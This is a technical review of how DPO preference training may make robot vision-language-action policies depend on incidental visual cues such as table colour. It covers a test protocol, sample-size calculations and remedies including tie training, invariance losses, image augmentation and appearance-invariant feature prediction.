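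Some methods build the map by masking parts of the image. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blurred random sets of patches 100 times and scored each patch by how much the predicted action changed when it was among those blurred. When they altered irrelevant parts of the image, changes in this map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the type of alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. They also calculated what share of the most important patches lay in irrelevant regions. For π0.5, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with success across 41 tasks when they counted the top 10 per cent of patches, which gave the strongest result of the five settings they tried. The correlation may partly reflect task difficulty, since an unfamiliar task could both lower success and scatter the important patches.

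Even this method is poorly suited to testing whether a policy relies on the colour of a table. Blurring some patches of a uniformly grey table leaves the same grey visible in the others, so no single patch may seem important even when the colour determines the robot's movement. The researchers also classify table surfaces as relevant to the task because they support the objects, so a policy that relied on the table's colour would get a good score. Changing the entire background is a better test for a cue that fills the image.

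### A test protocol for DPO

Combining these methods can test whether DPO itself made a policy depend on the background. The test compares three policies: the base policy, the DPO policy and a policy cloned from only the preferred items in the DPO data. The clone should start from the same base policy and receive the same number of updates as the DPO policy. If the clone's success rate drops as much on a grey background as the DPO policy's does, the preferred data or the extra training is enough to explain the drop. If only the DPO policy's success rate drops, the cause must involve the rejected items or the way the DPO loss function uses them.

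All three policies attempt the task in the original scene and on several new backgrounds, starting from the same block positions. One new colour is not enough, because a policy might happen to represent grey in an unusual way. The base policy must still succeed fairly often on each background, or there is no room for a further fall. Subtracting the clone's excess drop from the DPO policy's cancels out the base policy and leaves the part specific to preference training:

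$$\left(S_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{original}}-S_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{shifted}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{clone}}^{\text{original}}-S_{\text{clone}}^{\text{shifted}}\right).$$

The next step applies the idea behind CFNBC to preference pairs that the policy did not train on. One renders their images again with the other background and recomputes the preference margin $m$. The two actions in each pair stay the same, so a policy that judged them by the position of the blocks would have a similar margin with both backgrounds.

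In the earlier example, the right one of two movements had a probability of 0.70 on white and 0.55 on grey under the base policy, and 0.75 and 0.45 after DPO. The margins are

$$m_{\text{white}}=\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}-\log\frac{0.70}{0.30}=0.25, \qquad m_{\text{grey}}=\log\frac{0.45}{0.55}-\log\frac{0.55}{0.45}=-0.40.$$

DPO gave the policy the right preference on white and the opposite one on grey. A margin near zero on grey would instead mean that the training had little effect there.

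The fine-tuned policy inherited part of its dependence on the cue from the base policy, whose log-odds for the right movement were already 0.65 lower on grey than on white. The gap between the margins shows that DPO increased this difference by another 0.65.

When the two attempts in a pair have different images, each can be shown on either a white or a grey table, which gives four versions of the pair. Suppose the preferred attempt was on the white table and the rejected one on the grey. If the margin is large in that version but vanishes or reverses when the tables are swapped, the policy has learned to treat movements differently according to the table's colour.

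The last step is to retrain the policy with the cue balanced. In a simulator, one can render the same preference data in three ways:

- with a white table only, as in the original training;
- with white and grey tables, each equally common among preferred and rejected items;
- with white and grey tables, where the colour goes with the preferred item.

If both items in a pair share an image, the experimenter has to balance which movement is preferred on each colour instead. "Left" should be preferred equally often on white and grey in the balanced version, and mostly on white in the correlated version.

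The correlated version is needed because adding grey images in the balanced version both breaks the link between white and success and gives the policy practice with grey. If both two-colour versions did equally well on grey, the original policy's problem would have been unfamiliarity. If only the balanced version did well, the correlation would be the cause. The correlated version by itself can show only that a policy can learn such a cue through DPO, not that the original policy had learned one.

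Every failed attempt should also have a label for what the robot did, as in the experiments that measured a shortcut rate. The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column covers policies that locate the blocks less accurately on grey or have drifted on unfamiliar images.

| Measurement | Cue reliance | General decline | Poorer vision or drift on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the original scene | Same or higher | Lower | Same or higher |
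| Excess drop | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Margin after the background swap | Shifts towards the movement that goes with the colour | Similar on both tables | Changes without a consistent direction |
| Failures on the new background | Mostly the movement that the cue predicts | Varied, in both scenes | Varied, mostly on the new background |
| Retraining with both colours | Only the balanced version helps | Neither version helps much | Both versions help |

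The success rates from the stacking studies provide results for only the first two rows, where cue reliance can't be distinguished from poorer vision or drift.

A real policy may have both declined in general and learned a cue, in which case it would do worse in the original scene and still have a positive excess drop. General decline alone can also produce a positive excess drop if the base policy was already close to failing on grey, so the margins matter as well as the success rates.

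### How many attempts the test needs

Comparisons of success rates need far more attempts than most robot studies run. The usual standard is 80 per cent power, meaning that a real difference of the expected size would be statistically significant in four out of five experiments. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

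attempts. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. To distinguish the 42 and 26 per cent that Xia and colleagues' base and DPO policies scored on grey, each policy would need

$$n=\frac{7.84\,(0.2436+0.1924)}{0.16^2}\approx 134$$

attempts. With 50 attempts each, the power would be only about 40 per cent.

The excess drop needs more attempts because it combines four uncertain success rates, one for each policy in each scene. With rates of 50 and 26 per cent for the DPO policy and 46 and 42 per cent for the base policy, detecting an excess drop of 20 points takes

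$$n=\frac{7.84\,(0.2500+0.1924+0.2484+0.2436)}{0.20^2}\approx 183$$

attempts in each of the four cells, or about 730 in all. Adding the clone brings the total to about 1,100. With the same rates, 50 attempts per cell would give a power of about 31 per cent. The 128 attempts that Zhu and colleagues used would give about 65 per cent, and the 20 attempts common on real robots about 15 per cent.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many attempts, so detecting an excess drop of 10 points would take more than 700 attempts per cell, which is practical in simulation. A test using the 1,076 background tasks in LIBERO-Plus, with as many attempts in the original scenes, could detect an excess drop of about 9 points even in the least favourable case, where every success rate is near 50 per cent.

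Starting both policies from the same block positions can reduce the number of attempts needed, because some positions are hard for both. If the correlation between their outcomes were 0.3, distinguishing 42 from 26 per cent would take about 94 attempts per policy instead of 134. The analysis would then have to compare the policies position by position.

More attempts cannot make up for having only one training run. Suppose that fine-tuning the same base policy with different random seeds produced excess drops with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test of a single run would then have a power of at most about 52 per cent for a 20-point effect, however many attempts it included. Testing five runs with about 60 attempts per scene each, and the base policy with about 300 per scene, would restore the power to 80 per cent. The variation between runs is unknown for the stacking policies, since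 neither study reports repeated fine-tuning with different seeds.

The preference margins take much less effort to measure, because the robot does not have to move and each comparison yields a number instead of a success or a failure. An experimenter could therefore compute the margins first, on a few hundred held-out pairs and many backgrounds, and then run the long series of attempts only on the backgrounds where the margin reverses.

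## Which changes to data or training reduce the reliance?

Researchers have made robot policies less dependent on incidental features by changing the training data, the objective or the features that the policy predicts. Most used behaviour cloning or online reinforcement learning. No published experiment has applied such a remedy to a DPO-trained robot policy and then tested it by changing only the background, so any benefit for DPO must be inferred from other kinds of training.

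### Balancing the backgrounds

If the recordings come from several scenes, the simplest remedy is to pair each success with a failure from the same scene. In the earlier assembly example, red pieces were much more common among the successes than among the failures. Pairing within each texture makes them equally common in both groups. However, if each attempt appears in only one pair, the 44 successes with red pieces give 44 pairs and the 10 with wood-grained pieces give only 10, so the policy gets little training on wood-grained pieces unless those pairs are weighted more heavily.

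If every recording shows the same white table, there are no other backgrounds to balance against it. Someone has to add them by rendering or editing the images, and each edit must leave the recorded action correct. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of image editing. The study trained π0.5 by behaviour cloning to put a named object into a named container on a real robot. Some training images from the wrist camera were edited to include a distracting object away from the path of the grasp. With these edits, the robot went for a distractor near the wrist camera in 36 per cent of trials, down from 68 per cent of 50 trials without them.

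In the main test of 50 layouts, success was 42 per cent without edits and 52 per cent with them. Success was 40 per cent when the inserted objects could also appear in the gripper's path, where the recorded movement would hit them. These differences in success could be due to chance, but the fall in distraction is too large to be explained by chance.

Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 reduced the distraction rate only from 68 to 66 per cent. The researchers explain this with conditional information. Let $d$ be the decision, $s$ the shortcut and $e$ the evidence that ought to determine the decision. If shortcut and evidence always agree in the demonstrations, then

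$$I(d;e\mid s)=0,$$

meaning that the evidence adds nothing once the shortcut is known. More demonstrations of the same kind leave this at zero. An inserted object breaks the agreement, because the most prominent thing in the image is no longer always the target.

The full method, which also uses more detailed instructions and relabelled recordings of random and failed movements, reached 84 per cent. In a simulated test, the researchers trained policies on clean scenes and ran them in scenes with random textures, lighting and clutter. The full method succeeded in 58.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 49.8 per cent without the image edits.

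### Ties between robot actions

Tie training adds pairs of equally good items and labels one of each pair as preferred at random. Moya and colleagues tested it on artificial data and a language model. For a robot, a tie would be two actions that work equally well for the same image and instruction, such as gripping a symmetrical block from the left or from the right. To target the background, the training data would show both grips on white, grey and patterned tables, with the preferred grip chosen at random each time. Random labels push the margin between the two grips towards zero. If DPO had taught the policy to favour the left grip on white tables and the right grip on grey ones, the ties would penalise both preferences.

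Showing one action on two backgrounds expresses an invariance constraint, which requires the policy to give that action the same probability on both backgrounds. It is not a tie, and it is not a DPO pair because DPO compares two actions for one image.

Some methods for image-and-text models compare the same answer under two images, but they do so to make the model more sensitive to the image. *mDPO* (2024) trains a model to favour a good answer more strongly with the original image than with a cropped one. The crop removes evidence, so a model that ignores the image does badly on this objective. Repainting a table grey removes no evidence about where the blocks are. Treating the grey version as the worse image would therefore teach the robot to act differently when the table is grey, reinforcing the reliance on colour that training should remove.

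Ties can counteract a dependence that DPO adds, but not one that the policy learned from cloning, because the DPO loss measures changes relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the left grip a probability of 0.6 on the white table and 0.4 on the grey one, although both grips are equally good on both tables. The margin is zero when the trained policy keeps those odds, so ties preserve them. An invariance constraint would pull the two probabilities together whatever caused the difference.

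Reliable ties also take many attempts to collect, because two grips that each worked once may have different success rates. If both work about 80 per cent of the time, measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 490 attempts per grip, which is practical only in a simulator that can return to the same state. The ties need not be exact, since near-ties worked almost as well in Moya and colleagues' simulation, but systematic errors matter. The method's developers agree, in the discussion of their post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, that ties cannot take a model beyond the measure of quality used to declare the items equal. If a grip that scrapes the tower is still labelled a success, the ties will teach the robot that scraping does not matter.

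Random labels are not the only way to train on ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* gives a tied judgment its own probability. In one version, with $z=\beta m$ for the scaled margin and a constant $\nu>1$ that sets how common ties are,

$$P(\text{tie})=(\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(z-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-z-\log\nu).$$

With $\nu=3$, the probability of a tie falls from 0.50 at a scaled margin of 0 to 0.25 at a margin of 2, so training on a tie again moves the margin towards zero.

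### Choosing which ties to add

A policy learns nothing from a tie if its margin on that tie is already zero, so *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) chooses which ties to train on to make better use of a limited number. The procedure first trains a model on the ordinary preference pairs and uses it to score every candidate tie. It then trains a new model, from the original starting point, on the ordinary pairs plus the best-scoring ties.

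The scoring can work in two ways. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of the DPO loss on a tie, averaged over both possible labels, is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)\Delta\phi_s,$$

where $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in spurious features between the two items. An influence score combines this gradient with the curvature of the DPO loss to estimate how much the tie would reduce the spurious part of the model's margins. The cheaper margin score is just the size of $z$, which requires only the probabilities from the trained model and the reference model. If the spurious differences among the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $z\tanh(z/2)$. A tie with a scaled margin of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

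The researchers tested both scores on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, the model trained with ordinary DPO correctly ranked 30.5 per cent of the pairs in which irrelevant details favoured the worse hotel. Adding 500 random ties raised this to 74.6 per cent, while adding the 500 with the largest margins instead raised it to 92.1 per cent. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the safe answers usually contained more emojis during training but fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3 per cent with 500 random ties and 68.4 per cent with 500 selected ones. The advantage over random ties shrank as the selection approached the whole pool.

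When the emoji correlation stayed the same, adding the full pool of ties lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent. With all 2,000 hotel ties, a newly trained model reached 95.3 per cent under the reversed correlation, but a model that continued from the earlier DPO training reached only 80.2 per cent and still reacted strongly to the irrelevant details. Developers may therefore have to repeat the preference training to repair a finished DPO policy.

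Nobody has tried this selection on robots. The margin score would be easy to compute because the robot does not have to move, but it could select false ties, where the margin is large because one grip is better and the policy has learned this. The language-model experiments largely avoided this problem by editing only details that did not affect quality. With robots, one could compute the margin for the same two grips against several backgrounds and select the ties where it varies most, because a real difference between the grips should produce a similar margin against every background.

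### Preference training that increases the use of vision

Chen and colleagues showed with their method, VISTA, that DPO can make a robot policy's actions depend more on the image. VISTA starts with OpenVLA, trained to imitate demonstrations and predict eight movements at a time. Tracking software follows 900 points in the camera image over the next eight frames, keeps those that move, and draws the paths of 16 of them onto the current image. The policy must then predict the movements that match these paths.

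In the first pair, the preferred sequence of movements is $a_1$, recorded for the annotated image $\tilde{o}_1$, and the rejected sequence is $a_2$, taken from another training example with image $\tilde{o}_2$. In the second pair, $a_2$ is preferred for $\tilde{o}_2$ and $a_1$ is rejected. Training uses the standard DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples.

This swap prevents one of the problems with rejected actions made from noise. A policy that favoured $a_1$ regardless of the image would lower the loss on one pair but raise it by at least as much on the other. To lower the loss on both, it has to use the image or the accompanying prompt. It can still use the wrong part of the image, though. If $\tilde{o}_1$ shows a white table and $\tilde{o}_2$ a grey one, table colour is enough to match each sequence to its image.

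The camera image shows no paths when the robot works, so a last stage transfers what the policy has learned to ordinary images. This stage repeats behaviour cloning on the demonstrations while training the policy's internal features on each plain image to resemble those of the frozen DPO model on the annotated version. Without this feature matching, both success and the measured use of vision were lower.

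To measure the use of vision, the researchers added heavy noise to the image $o$ to obtain $o'$ and calculated, for each action token,

$$\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid o,q,a^{<\tau})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o',q,a^{<\tau})\right),$$

where $a^{<\tau}$ stands for the tokens already produced. A value near zero means that destroying the image hardly changes the prediction. Across 100 attempts by the cloned policy, this value was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. The DPO stage raised it substantially, and the last stage kept much of the increase.

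Average success on LIBERO rose from 76.3 to 79.4 per cent, over 2,000 attempts for each policy. The 95 per cent interval for this gain runs from about 0.5 to 5.7 points. The researchers also trained policies in three environments of CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and tested them in a fourth. OpenVLA completed 3.34 tasks on average with VISTA and 3.31 without it, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 4.02 with it and 3.87 without it. CALVIN's environments differ in both desk texture and the position of fixtures such as the drawer, so these results do not isolate the effect of a visual shift.

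The measure of visual dependence has the same limitation as the swapped pairs. Heavy noise hides both the blocks and the table, so a policy that relied on table colour could also score highly. VISTA is therefore good evidence that DPO does not necessarily weaken the use of vision, but not evidence that DPO removes reliance on spurious cues.

### Penalising the wrong reactions

An invariance constraint can also make a policy ignore changes that matter. A policy that makes the same movement whatever the camera shows satisfies the constraint but can't find the block. PAIR-VLA, the method in *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), therefore supplements PPO with both an invariance term and a term that rewards the policy for reacting when the target moves.

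For each camera image $o$, the simulator supplies two variants. In $o_{\text{same}}$, the robot, the target and the plate appear in the same places on a different background, without the distracting objects. In $o_{\text{moved}}$, the target has a new position or orientation. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda_1\,\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_{\text{same}})\right)-\lambda_2\min\left(c,\,\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_{\text{moved}})\right)\right),$$

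leaving out the instruction. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms, and the cap $c$ stops the policy from lowering the loss without limit by making its two predictions ever more different.

The table gives π0.5's success rates in per cent on a simulated pick-and-place task. Each figure averages three runs of 128 attempts.

| Training | New table texture | New lighting | New target pose | More clutter | Average |
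|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| PPO and invariance | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| PPO and sensitivity | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| PPO and both terms | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

With both terms, the average rose by 16.62 points for π0.5 and by 9.10 points (from 77.90 to 87.00 per cent) for OpenVLA. On new table textures, OpenVLA improved from 87.0 to 94.5 per cent. Results for lighting also improved, although the image variants did not change the lighting.

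π0.5's success with new target poses went up, so invariance alone did not make it ignore the target. The task reward probably prevented this, because a robot that ignores the target gets no reward. The sensitivity term is a weak safeguard by itself because it rewards any change in the action, not just the right one.

In the PerturBot experiments, removing the wrist camera made a policy less distractible but also deprived it of information it needed. The robot chose the distractor in 12 per cent of trials instead of 68, but it chose the instructed object in only 48 per cent instead of 88. Liu and colleagues therefore score a policy on both its stability under irrelevant edits and its correct response to relevant ones. Across 36 trained policies, this combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success in trials designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 0.44 for stability alone.

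One could add the invariance term to the DPO loss, because it needs only an edited copy of each recorded image. In the earlier example, where DPO widened the gap between the white and grey tables from 0.15 to 0.30, the KL divergence is 0.05 before DPO and 0.19 after it, so the term would penalise the gap that existed before DPO as well as the increase. But offline training has no task reward to penalise a policy that stops responding to the blocks. Only the preference pairs could do that, and pairs made from noise do it poorly, because a policy can often reject an absurd movement without using the image.

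### Predicting features that ignore appearance

Kim and colleagues' Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL) changes what the policy has to predict. It first trains two video encoders on altered copies of robot recordings. One learns to produce similar features for the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. The other learns to produce similar features for different clips with the same visual alteration. A further loss term discourages overlap between the two sets of features, so that the first set describes the task and the second describes the appearance.

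The policy then learns by behaviour cloning while also learning to predict the task features of the next few frames from the current image. The part of the network that outputs actions receives this prediction and a description of the current image that training has separated from the appearance features.

In the LIBERO test with swapped camera views, ordinary cloning had a success rate of zero and a shortcut score of 0.73, while DILL reached 58 per cent success and a score of 0.05. When the policy predicted ordinary future features, which still included appearance, success stayed at zero and the shortcut score was 0.65. In a similar test on a real robot, DILL raised success from 29.7 to 80.2 per cent. A version that predicted present rather than future task features did about as well, at 83.3 per cent, and neither version took the shortcut. The target's invariance to appearance therefore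 seems to matter more for removing shortcuts than predicting the future does.

The table compares three policies on LIBERO-Plus, with results in per cent. All three used only the main camera. The cloning baseline had the same architecture as DILL and was trained on the same altered recordings, but without feature targets.

| Policy | Original scene | New background | New lighting | New camera view | Image noise | Average under shifts |
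|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning baseline | 82.0 | 50.5 | 56.8 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 93.6 | 76.8 | 10.4 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's success rate fell by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 43.8 for the cloning baseline. Both started from about the same success rate, so the smaller drop reflects better visual robustness rather than general improvement. But on new backgrounds, DILL lost 11.6 points while OpenVLA-OFT lost only 1.7. DILL's lead comes from camera views and image noise, so it would be a doubtful choice if the only problem were table colour.

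Kim and colleagues also warn that invariance can remove useful information. A background pattern that is irrelevant in one task may be something the robot must respond to in another.

### Augmenting images during reinforcement learning

A simpler approach is to alter the training images at random and leave the loss unchanged. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) found that this can ruin a policy. The study used PPO, which trains an actor, the policy itself, and a critic that estimates how well an attempt is going. Training images were either blended in equal parts with random photographs, a method called overlay, or shifted by up to 10 pixels. The robot always received unaltered images while acting.

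Training collapsed when the actor received overlaid images during updates. π0.5's average success on the visual tests in LIBERO-Plus fell to 4.3 per cent when only the actor received them and to 0.1 per cent when both the actor and the critic did. GR00T N1.5, the other VLA tested, also collapsed. The researchers suspect that the actor produced so many bad actions that PPO's limit on update size discarded much of the training signal. Giving the overlaid images only to the critic avoided the collapse. The table shows success in per cent for critic-only augmentation.

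| Model and augmentation | Original | Average under shifts | Camera | Noise | Background texture | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.2 | 73.9 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 |
| π0.5, overlay | 98.0 | 81.7 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 |
| GR00T, none | 95.4 | 66.0 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 |
| GR00T, overlay | 97.4 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 61.6 |
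| GR00T, shift | 96.4 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 |

Even when applied only to the critic, overlay augmentation lowered GR00T's success by 3.1 points on new textures and 5.4 points with new camera views. Combining overlay and shift gave averages of 75.9 per cent for π0.5 and 69.0 per cent for GR00T, both lower than the better of the two augmentations alone. Each configuration had a single training run, so differences of a few points may not recur if training is repeated.

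Part of π0.5's gain under the visual shifts came from better performance overall. Its success rate rose by 7.8 points under the shifts and 4.8 points in the original scenes, so the drop caused by the shifts shrank by only 3.0 points. On background textures, the gain of 0.8 points is two more tasks completed out of 258.

This recipe does not transfer to DPO, which has no critic, so the altered images would have to go to the policy itself. That need not cause the same collapse, because DPO does not limit updates the way PPO does, and the trained and reference policies can both process the same altered image. It is unknown whether this would reduce reliance on spurious cues.

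### Costs and missing tests

The remedies differ widely in what they require.

| Remedy | Tested with | Evidence under visual shifts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image edits in *PerturBot* | Behaviour cloning | Simulation and real robot | Edits that keep the recorded action correct |
| Selected ties | DPO on language models | None on robots | Finding equally good actions, then retraining |
| VISTA | DPO followed by cloning | Only mixed with other changes | Point tracking and two more training stages |
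| PAIR-VLA | PPO | Simulation | Object masks and two extra images per step of training |
| DILL | Behaviour cloning | Simulation and real robot | Encoder training on 8.4 million frames |
| Critic-only augmentation | PPO | Simulation | A second pass through the model during training |

None of these changes makes the finished policy process extra images. Policy Contrastive Decoding, by contrast, needs no training but roughly doubled OpenVLA's computing time per step. FlowPRO's regulariser addresses a different problem, in which DPO makes even the preferred action less likely.

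If a policy performs worse on grey backgrounds after DPO, balancing the backgrounds and adding an invariance term are the easiest remedies to try, because both can reuse the recorded pairs. Testing them separately would show which one helps. A further run with ties would help show whether DPO introduced the dependence on background, since ties counteract only the dependence that DPO added.
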